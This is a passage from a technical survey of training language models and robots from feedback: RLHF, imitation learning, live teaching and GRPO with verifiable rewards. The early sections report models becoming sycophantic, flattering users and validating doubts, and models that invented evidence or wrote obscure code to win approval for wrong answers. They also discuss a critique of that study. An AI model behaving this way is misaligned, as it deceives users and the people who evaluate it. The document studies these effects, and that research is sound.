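Raters can share a bias as well as make random errors. One such bias favours sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising against models of those preferences sometimes made answers less truthful.

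A small bias in ratings can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose a user makes a false claim, and raters prefer the answer that agrees with it to the one that corrects it 62% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives agreement a reward 0.5 higher than correction. If the starting model agrees with such claims 30% of the time, the best policy under the RLHF objective agrees 41% of the time with a penalty strength of $\beta = 1$, and more than 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

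In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out general conditions under which training increases sycophancy. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy grows if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its correcting answers. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough, even if the average favours correction. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed sycophancy in every configuration tested. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

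Shapira and colleagues also note that the effect nearly disappears if the starting model is confident of the truth. This protection weakens as optimisation gets stronger. If the starting model in the example above agrees with false claims only 1% of the time, training raises the rate to 1.6% with $\beta = 1$ but to 60% with $\beta = 0.1$.

Something similar seems to have happened in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy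 in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A thumbs-up rates one answer instead of comparing two, but it also leaves out the reason for the rating. The user may have liked the answer because it was correct or because it was flattering. OpenAI's case is still weak evidence about ratings alone, because the company changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report an experiment that separated the causes. Human ratings also aren't the only possible source of sycophancy, since it increased in Olmo 3 after training on machine-made preference pairs.

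Raters who can't easily check an answer may also reward whichever one sounds more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long stories and programming problems. They asked people to judge whether the answers a model gave before and after reinforcement learning were correct. The judges had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. A false approval is a wrong answer that a judge accepted as correct.

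| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories; model of users' comparisons between chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories; model of people's judgments of correctness | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs; the two easiest tests for each problem | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The proportion of correct answers barely changed. On the story questions, the trained models made up evidence or quoted selectively to defend wrong answers. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the judges' own simple tests despite being wrong. But only one of the three rewards came from comparisons, and the programming reward came from an automatic check used in place of human judgment.

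The story experiments also have serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories, so it couldn't recognise the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the reward from users' comparisons, the policy learned to give the same letter almost every time.

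They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to improve, but not all of the original result. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human judges. They also found cut-off text in the programming task, but doubted that it explained most of the effect there.

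Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that cutting long texts is common in reinforcement learning software. They had withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents. This reasonably defends the reward model's limits, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy. A policy that can't find the right answer earns no extra reward for being honest. Their story results are therefore better evidence about training when nobody can check the answer than about RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute this evidence that the effect is large in ordinary training.

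### How much of this is the comparison's fault?

In theory, learning from comparisons need not be much harder than learning from numerical rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove this for a wide range of problems by placing an interface between the raters and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface tracks every reward function that fits the comparisons so far. If those functions give roughly the same reward for a new rollout, the interface returns that reward to the algorithm without asking the raters for another comparison.

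If the candidate reward functions disagree about a new rollout, raters compare it many times with a fixed reference rollout. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward gap and discards the candidates that no longer fit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, for example, a 73% share becomes a gap of 1. The algorithm then needs no more rollouts than it would with numerical rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how complex the reward is, not on how many rollouts the algorithm uses.

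This result assumes that a true reward exists and belongs to a known family of functions. It also assumes that the learner knows the formula linking reward gaps to choices, and that this formula does not become too flat. If raters always pick the better option, however small the gap, the learner can't infer anything about its size from their choices. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to identify.

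The flatness of the Bradley–Terry formula at large reward gaps can also increase the number of comparisons the method needs. When the gap is near 1, a small change in it noticeably changes the probability of a choice. When the gap is near 5, the rater's choice is almost certain, and the same change has about a thirtieth of the effect. The upper limit that Wang and colleagues prove for the number of comparisons grows with the square of this ratio, so allowing gaps of up to 5 instead of 1 raises the limit by a factor of about 870.

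Wang and colleagues also consider preferences that no reward can explain, for example when raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The goal is then to find a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. They show that this amounts to solving a two-player game.

Their main result shows that developers can often use choices instead of numerical scores. Because scores also leave out the rater's reasons, the result doesn't show that developers can do without explanations.

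However, richer feedback from the same raters would not fix everything. A rater who tries both averaging functions only on the list 2, 4, 9 won't write a comment about empty lists, because the problem hasn't occurred to them. A rater who believes a false argument may write a detailed comment supporting it. Users who enjoy flattery are unlikely to say that flattery is why they liked an answer.

When raters give reasons, some of their mistakes are easier to catch. If a rater approves an answer because "the captain dies in the fire", a second person can look for the fire in the story. If the rater only picks answer A, the second person has to judge both answers from scratch.

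Richer feedback helps only if someone acts on it. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the company's standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

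## What do demonstrations, corrections and live teaching add?

A rater who compares outputs can only choose among those the learner has already written. If two versions of the averaging function both crash on an empty list, picking the better one doesn't help the learner fix the crash. A teacher who demonstrates or corrects provides a better output, and one who teaches live can also adapt the next lesson to the learner's current mistakes.

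### Imitation and compounding errors

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*. The learner treats each of the teacher's actions as the right answer for the situation in which the teacher took it. If a demonstration consists of situations $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is behaviour cloning in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. A developer can train on a correction in the same way, using the corrected output as the target, or treat the correction as a comparison in which the corrected output is preferred to the original.

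Behaviour cloning is limited because demonstrations only contain situations the teacher gets into. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so recordings of good driving hardly ever show how to steer back from the edge. A learner that drifts towards the edge has few examples to follow and is likely to make another mistake.

Suppose a learner makes a mistake on one step in a thousand in familiar situations, but gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It gets about 5 steps wrong on average over 100 steps and about 19 over 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the errors. A learner that recovered immediately from every mistake would average 0.1 wrong steps over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

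Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost of following policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\pi^*$ be the teacher's policy. If the learner disagrees with the teacher at a rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations the teacher visits, then

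$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

In the worst case, the extra cost really does grow with the square of the task's length.

### Asking about the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task. For each situation it reaches, the teacher gives the action they would have taken there, but the learner's own action is the one that counts.
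3. The developer adds the new labels to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and goes back to step 2.

A learner that drifts to the edge of the road therefore gets labels for driving at the edge. The limit on the extra cost changes too. If $\epsilon$ is the rate of disagreement in the situations that the learner itself reaches, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when a single mistake ruins the rest of the task, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

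Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which a person supplied the steering. Recording more of that person's laps didn't improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training and never fell off after fifteen.

In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never showed how to get free. DAgger's data soon included many situations where Mario was stuck, each labeled with the right buttons to press.

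A third experiment was closer to language modelling. The learner read a handwritten word letter by letter, using its guess for each letter to help predict the next. When it always saw the correct previous letter during training, it got 83.6% of test letters right. DAgger trained it on its own guesses and raised this to 85.5%. The gain is small, probably because a wrong guess affects only a small part of the input for the next letter.

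### How much does asking save?

Behaviour cloning may be better than its worst case suggests. The argument for quadratic growth holds the error rate $\epsilon$ fixed as the task gets longer. But a longer demonstration also contains more decisions, and a learner that applies the same rule at every step can learn from all of them.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) turn this idea into a proof for the logarithmic loss above in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They assume that the teacher always takes the same action in the same situation, and that the learner can copy the teacher exactly. The number of demonstrations needed then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. If the total reward has a fixed range, the number doesn't grow with length. Without further assumptions, no method that questions the teacher can do better in general.

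In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and teacher did not widen as the task got longer, consistent with the proof. Text generation experiments mostly agreed too, but less cleanly.

The proof is hard to apply to the kart and Mario experiments. The kart's learner was a linear formula applied to a 25 by 19 pixel image, and could hardly reproduce a human driver. Mario's teacher could read the game's internal state, while the learner had only features of the image. If a learner can't copy its teacher everywhere, it matters which situations it gets right, and DAgger concentrates the labels on situations the learner will meet. Foster and colleagues themselves expect interactive methods to have advantages that existing theory is too coarse to explain.

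The answer also depends on what counts as one unit of data. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations, while Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single labelled situations. Their method lets the learner attempt the task, asks the teacher to label one situation picked at random from the attempt, and updates the policy immediately. When a teacher labels a whole attempt, the learner can't use any of the labels until all of them have arrived.

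Li and Zhang compare the guarantees for behaviour cloning and for asking for labels. Suppose the total reward can range from 0 to $R$, one mistake reduces it by at most $\mu$, and a label given on request costs $C$ times as much as a label from an ordinary demonstration. Asking then has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. For example, if $R$ is 100 and $\mu$ is 2, a label on request must cost well under 50 times as much as an ordinary one. On several simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, asking matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels, although it gained less on the easier tasks.

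*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two ways of training a robot arm to push objects aside until it can grasp a target, using the same number of labels for each. The arm often blocks the camera, so the learner has only a partial view, while its teacher knows where every object is. With 26,373 labels on situations from the teacher's own attempts, the learner succeeded in 66.7% of simulated test scenes. With the same number of labels but supervision on situations the learner reached, it succeeded in 87.8%.

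This is strong evidence that the choice of situations can matter as much as the number of labels, at least when the learner sees less than its teacher. But the teacher was another trained policy, whose labels stay consistent however many it gives. Li and Zhang's teachers were also trained networks. A person taking five seconds per label would need about 37 hours to provide 26,373 labels.

### Live praise and criticism

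A teacher who can't easily name the right action can still react to what the learner does. In 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a method for learning from a trainer who watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. TAMER trains a model $\hat{H}(s, a)$ to predict the trainer's signal for action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction:

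$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s, a')$$

People need a moment to react, so TAMER spreads the credit for each signal over the last few actions. It doesn't add up future rewards, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered each action's consequences. For example, a trainer who approves of a move in Tetris has presumably thought about the gap it will leave.

Trainers taught a TAMER agent, which learns from human signals, to clear dozens of lines of Tetris within three games. Agents that learned from the game's score alone cleared almost none that early, but after thousands of games the best of them cleared far more than the TAMER agent.

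TAMER treats a trainer's signals as if the trainer gave each action a fixed value, but real trainers change their standards. An owner may praise a puppy for sitting at all, and a month later scold it for sitting slowly. TAMER's model would average the praise and the scolding into a value near zero.

In 2017, James MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people train this way. They asked participants to train a virtual dog whose behaviour improved, stayed the same or got worse over the session. Participants gave more positive feedback for the same behaviour when the dog had previously done worse.

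The method they built on this finding is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It reads the trainer's signal as an estimate of the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy usually does:

$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total from following the current policy from the start, and the advantage is $Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$. Suppose the policy earns 6 points on average from a state, and an action leads to 7. The advantage is +1, and the trainer should approve. If the policy later improves to an average of 8, an action worth 7 has an advantage of −1, and the trainer should disapprove.

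COACH then changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to the signal $f$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Approval makes the action more probable, disapproval makes it less probable, and a signal of zero changes nothing. PPO has to estimate what score to expect, whereas COACH assumes that the trainer has already compared the action with the policy's usual behaviour.

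MacGlashan and colleagues used the method to train a wheeled robot in five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. But the signals go out of date. Approval in the first minute means that an action was better than the learner's behaviour at the time. An hour later, the same action may no longer be an improvement, so a developer can't simply store the signals and reuse them on a better policy.

### What makes teaching interactive

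Trainers also use rewards to guide what the learner does next, which neither formula allows for. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. Participants could reward the robot's behaviour as a whole or attach a reward to a particular object. Many rewarded objects that the robot hadn't yet touched, such as an empty bowl on a shelf, because they were trying to tell it what to pick up next.

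A learner that treats such a reward as feedback on its last action will repeat that action. Thomaz and Breazeal therefore gave teachers a separate way to point out the object the robot should use next. The robot then needed about half as many training attempts. The improvement comes partly from the extra information and partly from no longer misinterpreting the rewards, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

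An interactive teacher sees the learner's next attempt, so they can choose each lesson in light of the last mistake, and the learner can ask them questions. A rater who labels pairs of answers in a queue has no reason to guide the next attempt, because they won't see it. Metz and colleagues note that live teaching requires communication in both directions, since a household robot's owner can only teach it well if they understand what it is doing and why. In their framework, feedback also depends on the teacher's knowledge and tiredness, and on what the interface lets the teacher see and do.

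DAgger is interactive in a narrow sense. The expert gives the correct action for every situation the current learner reaches. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the learner's actions and the expert's makes it hard for experts to give corrections. The HG-DAgger variant lets the expert watch and take over only when the learner gets into trouble.

Alternatively, the learner can decide when to request help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a method called ThriftyDAgger, which trains several versions of the policy and requests help from the teacher when they disagree or when the learner seems unlikely to finish the task. This saves the teacher's time but depends on how well the learner can detect situations it hasn't learned to handle. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025)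 points out that when a method measures unfamiliarity by prediction errors, random variation in its observations can make it keep requesting help in familiar situations.

The choice of lesson can matter more than the kind of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares a program that chooses lessons carefully with one that chooses the same number at random. The lessons come from small grid worlds that share one reward but differ in layout, some with lava to avoid. With every kind of feedback, the learner behaved almost perfectly on new layouts after carefully chosen lessons and clearly worse after random ones.

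The program that picked the lessons knew the correct reward and had a complete list of possible lessons, so its results are closer to an upper limit than to what a person would achieve. But they are consistent with a theorem in the same work that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward uncertain. In the averaging example, feedback on lists that contain numbers will never show what the user wants for an empty list.

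### Comparing the kinds of feedback formally

Jeon and colleagues' choice formula, known as *reward-rational choice*, lets us compare different kinds of feedback on the same scale. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to the user wanting `None` for an empty list and the user only wanting to avoid a crash. Of the three functions it knows, one returns `None`, one returns 0 and one crashes. A function has a reward of 3 if it satisfies the user and 0 otherwise, and the reliability $\beta$ is 1.

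| Feedback | Chance of this choice if the user wants `None` | Chance if the user only wants no crash | Learner's new belief that the user wants `None` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the `None` version to the crashing one | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Prefers the `None` version to the one that returns 0 | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| Writes the `None` version, out of all three | 91% | 49% | 65% |

The first comparison is useless for this question because both kinds of user would make the same choice. The second is informative, but someone has to think of showing that pair. The demonstration is almost as informative and doesn't require anyone to think of the pair in advance. This assumes that the user considered returning 0 and decided against it.

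A correction fits either pattern. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice among all the changes the person could have made, so the user's edit moves the learner's belief to 65%, just as a demonstration does. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* treats it as a choice between the corrected version and the original, which leaves the belief at 50%. How much the learner can infer from the same edit therefore depends on which alternatives it assumes the person had.

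The formula also covers an emergency stop. A person who halts a robot chooses a rollout where the robot stays in place over the one where it continues. The learner can infer that something bad lay ahead, but not what the robot should have done.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* also proves that, with unlimited feedback from a teacher who never makes mistakes, comparisons leave less doubt about the reward than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. This at first seems to favour RLHF. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible weights, and the size of the remaining region measures the doubt.

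This result holds because a complete set of comparisons ranks every possible rollout against every other, including bad ones against worse ones. Demonstrations only show that the best rollout beats the alternatives from the same starting point. If the user demonstrates the `None` version, for example, the demonstration doesn't show whether they would rather have a 0 or a crash.

Comparisons have an advantage over corrections for a different reason. In this analysis, a comparison can involve two rollouts with different starting points, whereas a correction starts from the same situation as the original attempt. Standard RLHF compares answers to the same prompt, so this part of the result gives ordinary preference labels no advantage over corrections.

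The result also applies to the full set of possible comparisons, not to one comparison against one demonstration. When a learner in one small grid world received between 1 and 20 pieces of random feedback, demonstrations left the least doubt about the reward at every amount. A single demonstration narrowed the possible rewards sharply. Comparisons came close only at around 15 pieces, while corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much more doubt remaining. A language model has far too many possible outputs for anyone to collect anything close to a complete set of comparisons.

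### An experiment with six types of feedback

These analyses measure uncertainty about the reward, but developers care about how well the trained policy behaves. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested this for six types of feedback in ten simulated environments: six with walking or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three with driving tasks.

A program generated all the feedback, using the true reward and policies that already performed well. It produced ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. It also sorted similar situations and actions into groups and produced two types of descriptive feedback about them. A description gave a group's average reward, and a descriptive preference showed which of two groups was better.

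For each type, the researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 short segments or groups, then trained a policy with PPO on the reward model's output. They repeated the procedure with five sets of feedback.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best policies, though demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. In three environments, some types of feedback produced policies as good as the expert's. In others, such as those with the swimming robot and a four-legged robot, every type did much worse than training on the true reward.

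When the researchers then added errors to the feedback, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became noticeably less accurate, while those learned from descriptions were less affected. Rewards learned from demonstrations matched the true reward poorly even without errors. They still produced a nearly expert policy in the humanoid walking task, which shows that a learned reward can train a robot to walk well even when it is wrong about much of what the robot might do.

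Descriptions had an advantage here that they wouldn't have if people gave the feedback. The program read the average true reward of each group directly from the simulator, which is close to giving the learner the answer. A person would have to score thousands of groups of joint angles and movements. Equal numbers of examples also don't mean equal effort, since demonstrating a task usually takes longer than rating an attempt. The experiment supports trying more types of feedback, but it doesn't show which type makes the best use of a person's time.

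Combining all six types by averaging their reward models worked as well as the best single type for one running robot, but no better than the average single type for a walking one.

### Demonstrations and conversations for language models

None of those environments involved language. For language models, the clearest comparison of demonstrations with preference labels is in *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), by Omar Shaikh and colleagues. Their method, DITTO, adapts a model to one person's taste, such as how they write emails, from fewer than ten examples.

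DITTO first fine-tunes the model on the demonstrations. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DITTO assumes that the person would prefer each demonstration to any of these answers. It also assumes that answers from later versions of the model are better than those from earlier ones. DITTO trains the model on the resulting comparisons as DPO does, then repeats the process. A handful of demonstrations can produce many comparisons without anyone labeling them.

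In one test, a member of the team wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of the original model's answers. The model trained with DITTO on the four demonstrations beat the one trained with DPO on the 500 labels. DPO with 500 labels still did worse when the pairs came from a model that had already learned from the demonstrations.

This is probably because the original model rarely wrote anything close to the person's style, so the labels could only show which of two unsuitable emails was better. The test involved one annotator and one writing task, and Shaikh and colleagues call it preliminary. DITTO also assumes that every demonstration is better than the model's own answers, so training this way will make the model worse once it writes better answers than the person.

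Users of chat services already give models a lot of feedback without being asked. A user who replies "some of my lists are empty" is correcting the model, and one who rephrases a request is signalling that something was wrong. Recent work tries to train models on these follow-up messages.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to train models on conversations with users. In the first, a model rewrites its earlier answer using the user's reply, and is then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, a reward model scores new answers using the user's past conversations. Both methods improved how well models followed instructions and adapted to individual users.

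*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the separate rewrite. The model processes its original answer again with the user's reply added to its input, which changes the probability of each token. For the averaging function, the reply about empty lists would raise the probability of a check on the first line. The model is then trained to give similar probabilities without the reply, a form of distillation that also works for written critiques. Training on real conversations improved results on standard tests of instruction following.

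Other results are less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether the content of users' feedback helps more than just knowing that they were dissatisfied. It helped on a benchmark of short questions written by researchers, but not on one with longer, more complex requests from real users. Many users write vague first requests, and a follow-up may add a new wish instead of pointing out a mistake. For example, if a user asks for code and only later mentions that it must handle empty lists, a model trained on that follow-up may be learning about this user's data rather than about good programming.

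### Where teaching falls short

A person's teaching time is hard to spread over millions of rollouts. The kart needed fifteen rounds of about 1,000 labels before it stopped falling off. At five labels a second, that is about 50 minutes of steering for one track, and for most of that time the kart didn't respond to the teacher's controls. A reward model can score new rollouts without the rater, but a DAgger teacher has to give new labels whenever the learner reaches new situations. Follow-up messages avoid this extra work because users write them anyway, but developers have no control over what the model learns from them.

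Teachers are also inconsistent. One programmer may return `None` for an empty list and another may raise an error, and a learner that imitates both will sometimes do one and sometimes the other. Foster and colleagues prove that when the teacher's own actions vary at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. DITTO may succeed partly because it learns from one person at a time.

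Finally, a demonstration requires someone who can do the task, whereas trainers who use TAMER or COACH only have to recognise progress. Imitation also doesn't reward a learner for outperforming its teacher. In the robot arm experiment, the teacher succeeded in 96.7% of test scenes and the best learner in 90.7%. *Physical AI* recommends learning from rewards instead when expert actions are expensive but the outcome is easy to verify.

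## What does feedback from an environment supply, and where does it fail?

If a program can check the result of an attempt, a model can learn from verifiable rewards by trial and error, without a teacher who knows how to do the task.

### Learning from a group of attempts

A standard algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO usually needs a second model, about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO gets that estimate from the policy's other attempts at the same task:

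1. The policy makes a group of $G$ attempts at one task.
2. An automatic check gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The result is the attempt's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

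4. Training makes every token of an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose the policy writes eight versions of the averaging function, and the test requires `None` for an empty list. If two versions pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing version gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing version gets −0.58. If only one version passes, its advantage is +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so a rare success has a larger effect.

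Like PPO, GRPO limits how far one group of attempts can change the policy. For each token, it maximises

$$\min\left(\rho A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the attempt. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a token from a passing attempt more than 20% more probable brings no further gain.

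GRPO can use a learned reward model instead of an automatic check, as DeepSeekMath did. Replacing that model with a test weakens one reason for the KL penalty, because a test works as well on unusual programs as on familiar ones. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics before other subjects, drops the penalty to encourage exploration. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools for mathematics, also omits it.

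### When a group teaches nothing

If all eight versions fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight pass. When the policy passes a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of such a wasted group is

$$D(p, G) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With a 1% pass rate and groups of eight, the chance that every attempt fails is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. Larger groups help, but slowly:

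| Pass rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |

The formula gives the same result for a 99% pass rate as for 1%, so a policy also learns little from tasks it has almost mastered.

The average pass rate over many tasks can hide this problem. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured it on grade-school mathematics problems, where the model's average pass rate was 32.5%. If every problem were equally hard, that rate would waste 56% of groups of two attempts. The measured share was 90%, because the model nearly always failed some problems and nearly always solved others. In one training run with groups of four, 69% of 800 groups were wasted, most of them because every attempt had failed.

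*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) proves that updates from groups with a single success are noisy because they depend on one attempt. If the only passing version of the averaging function happens to have long variable names, the policy will also become more likely to use long names.

One remedy is to discard the wasted groups. DAPO, the GRPO variant that *Reasoning Curriculum* uses, keeps only groups with at least one success and one failure. This gives cleaner updates but doesn't make successes more common. At a 1% pass rate, finding one usable group takes about 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 attempts.

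Nie and colleagues tried giving each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, regardless of the other results in its group. With groups of four, this raised the model's test accuracy from 25.5% to 73.8%, while a standard version that subtracts the group average reached 28.4%. With groups of eight, most of this gap disappeared, with the standard version reaching 81.7% and the simpler one 85.8%. These results come from short training runs, mainly with one model on one set of problems.

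Penalising a group of attempts that all failed makes them less likely, but it doesn't show what a successful attempt looks like. If the policy never succeeds, developers may need easier tasks or a few demonstrations before trial and error can work.

### DeepSeek-R1 and what automatic checks supply

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first applied this kind of training directly to a pretrained model, without demonstrations, to produce R1-Zero. It rewarded correct answers, using a rule to compare final answers in mathematics with the known ones, and a compiler and a set of tests to check code. The model earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

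During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average participant's score. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. This training included no demonstrations of these habits, although the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematical reasoning.

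The run had 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. A rater who spent one minute on each attempt would need more than 40 working years. Automatic checks can also reveal facts that people overlook, such as the crash on an empty list.

R1-Zero was less useful as an assistant. Its answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and it won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat answers. The final model, DeepSeek-R1, won 87.6% after training with demonstrations, other fine-tuning data and a reward model. The reward model was trained on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by another DeepSeek model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly higher than R1-Zero. Verifiable rewards had supplied most of the mathematical ability, but a good chat assistant needed other feedback.

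By December 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had called verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a review that Simon Willison (2025) quotes. The 2026 recipes described earlier, such as NVIDIA's, which uses 21 environments, extend the approach from mathematics and code to tool use and other tasks.

It is less clear how much new ability this training creates. In an analysis by Nie and colleagues, training raised the chance of solving a grade-school problem in one attempt by 11.9 percentage points, but raised the chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts by only 2.2 points. This suggests training mostly made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. But grade-school problems may leave little room for improvement over 100 attempts, so the result may not apply to harder tasks.

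### Does human judgment limit what a model can discover?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that models can go far beyond human knowledge only if they learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

They start by claiming that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model, and that new theorems and technologies aren't in it. The second point is hard to dispute, but a model trained on human data might still find something new by combining known ideas in a way nobody has tried.

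When an expert judges a proposed experiment without running it, the judgment is a prediction, which Silver and Sutton call "human prejudgement". A policy that learns from such judgments gets no reward for a strategy that works but looks bad to the expert. They call this an impenetrable ceiling on performance. The limit is real, but it depends on what people can recognise, and people can often recognise good performance of tasks they can't do themselves, as the backflipping robot showed.

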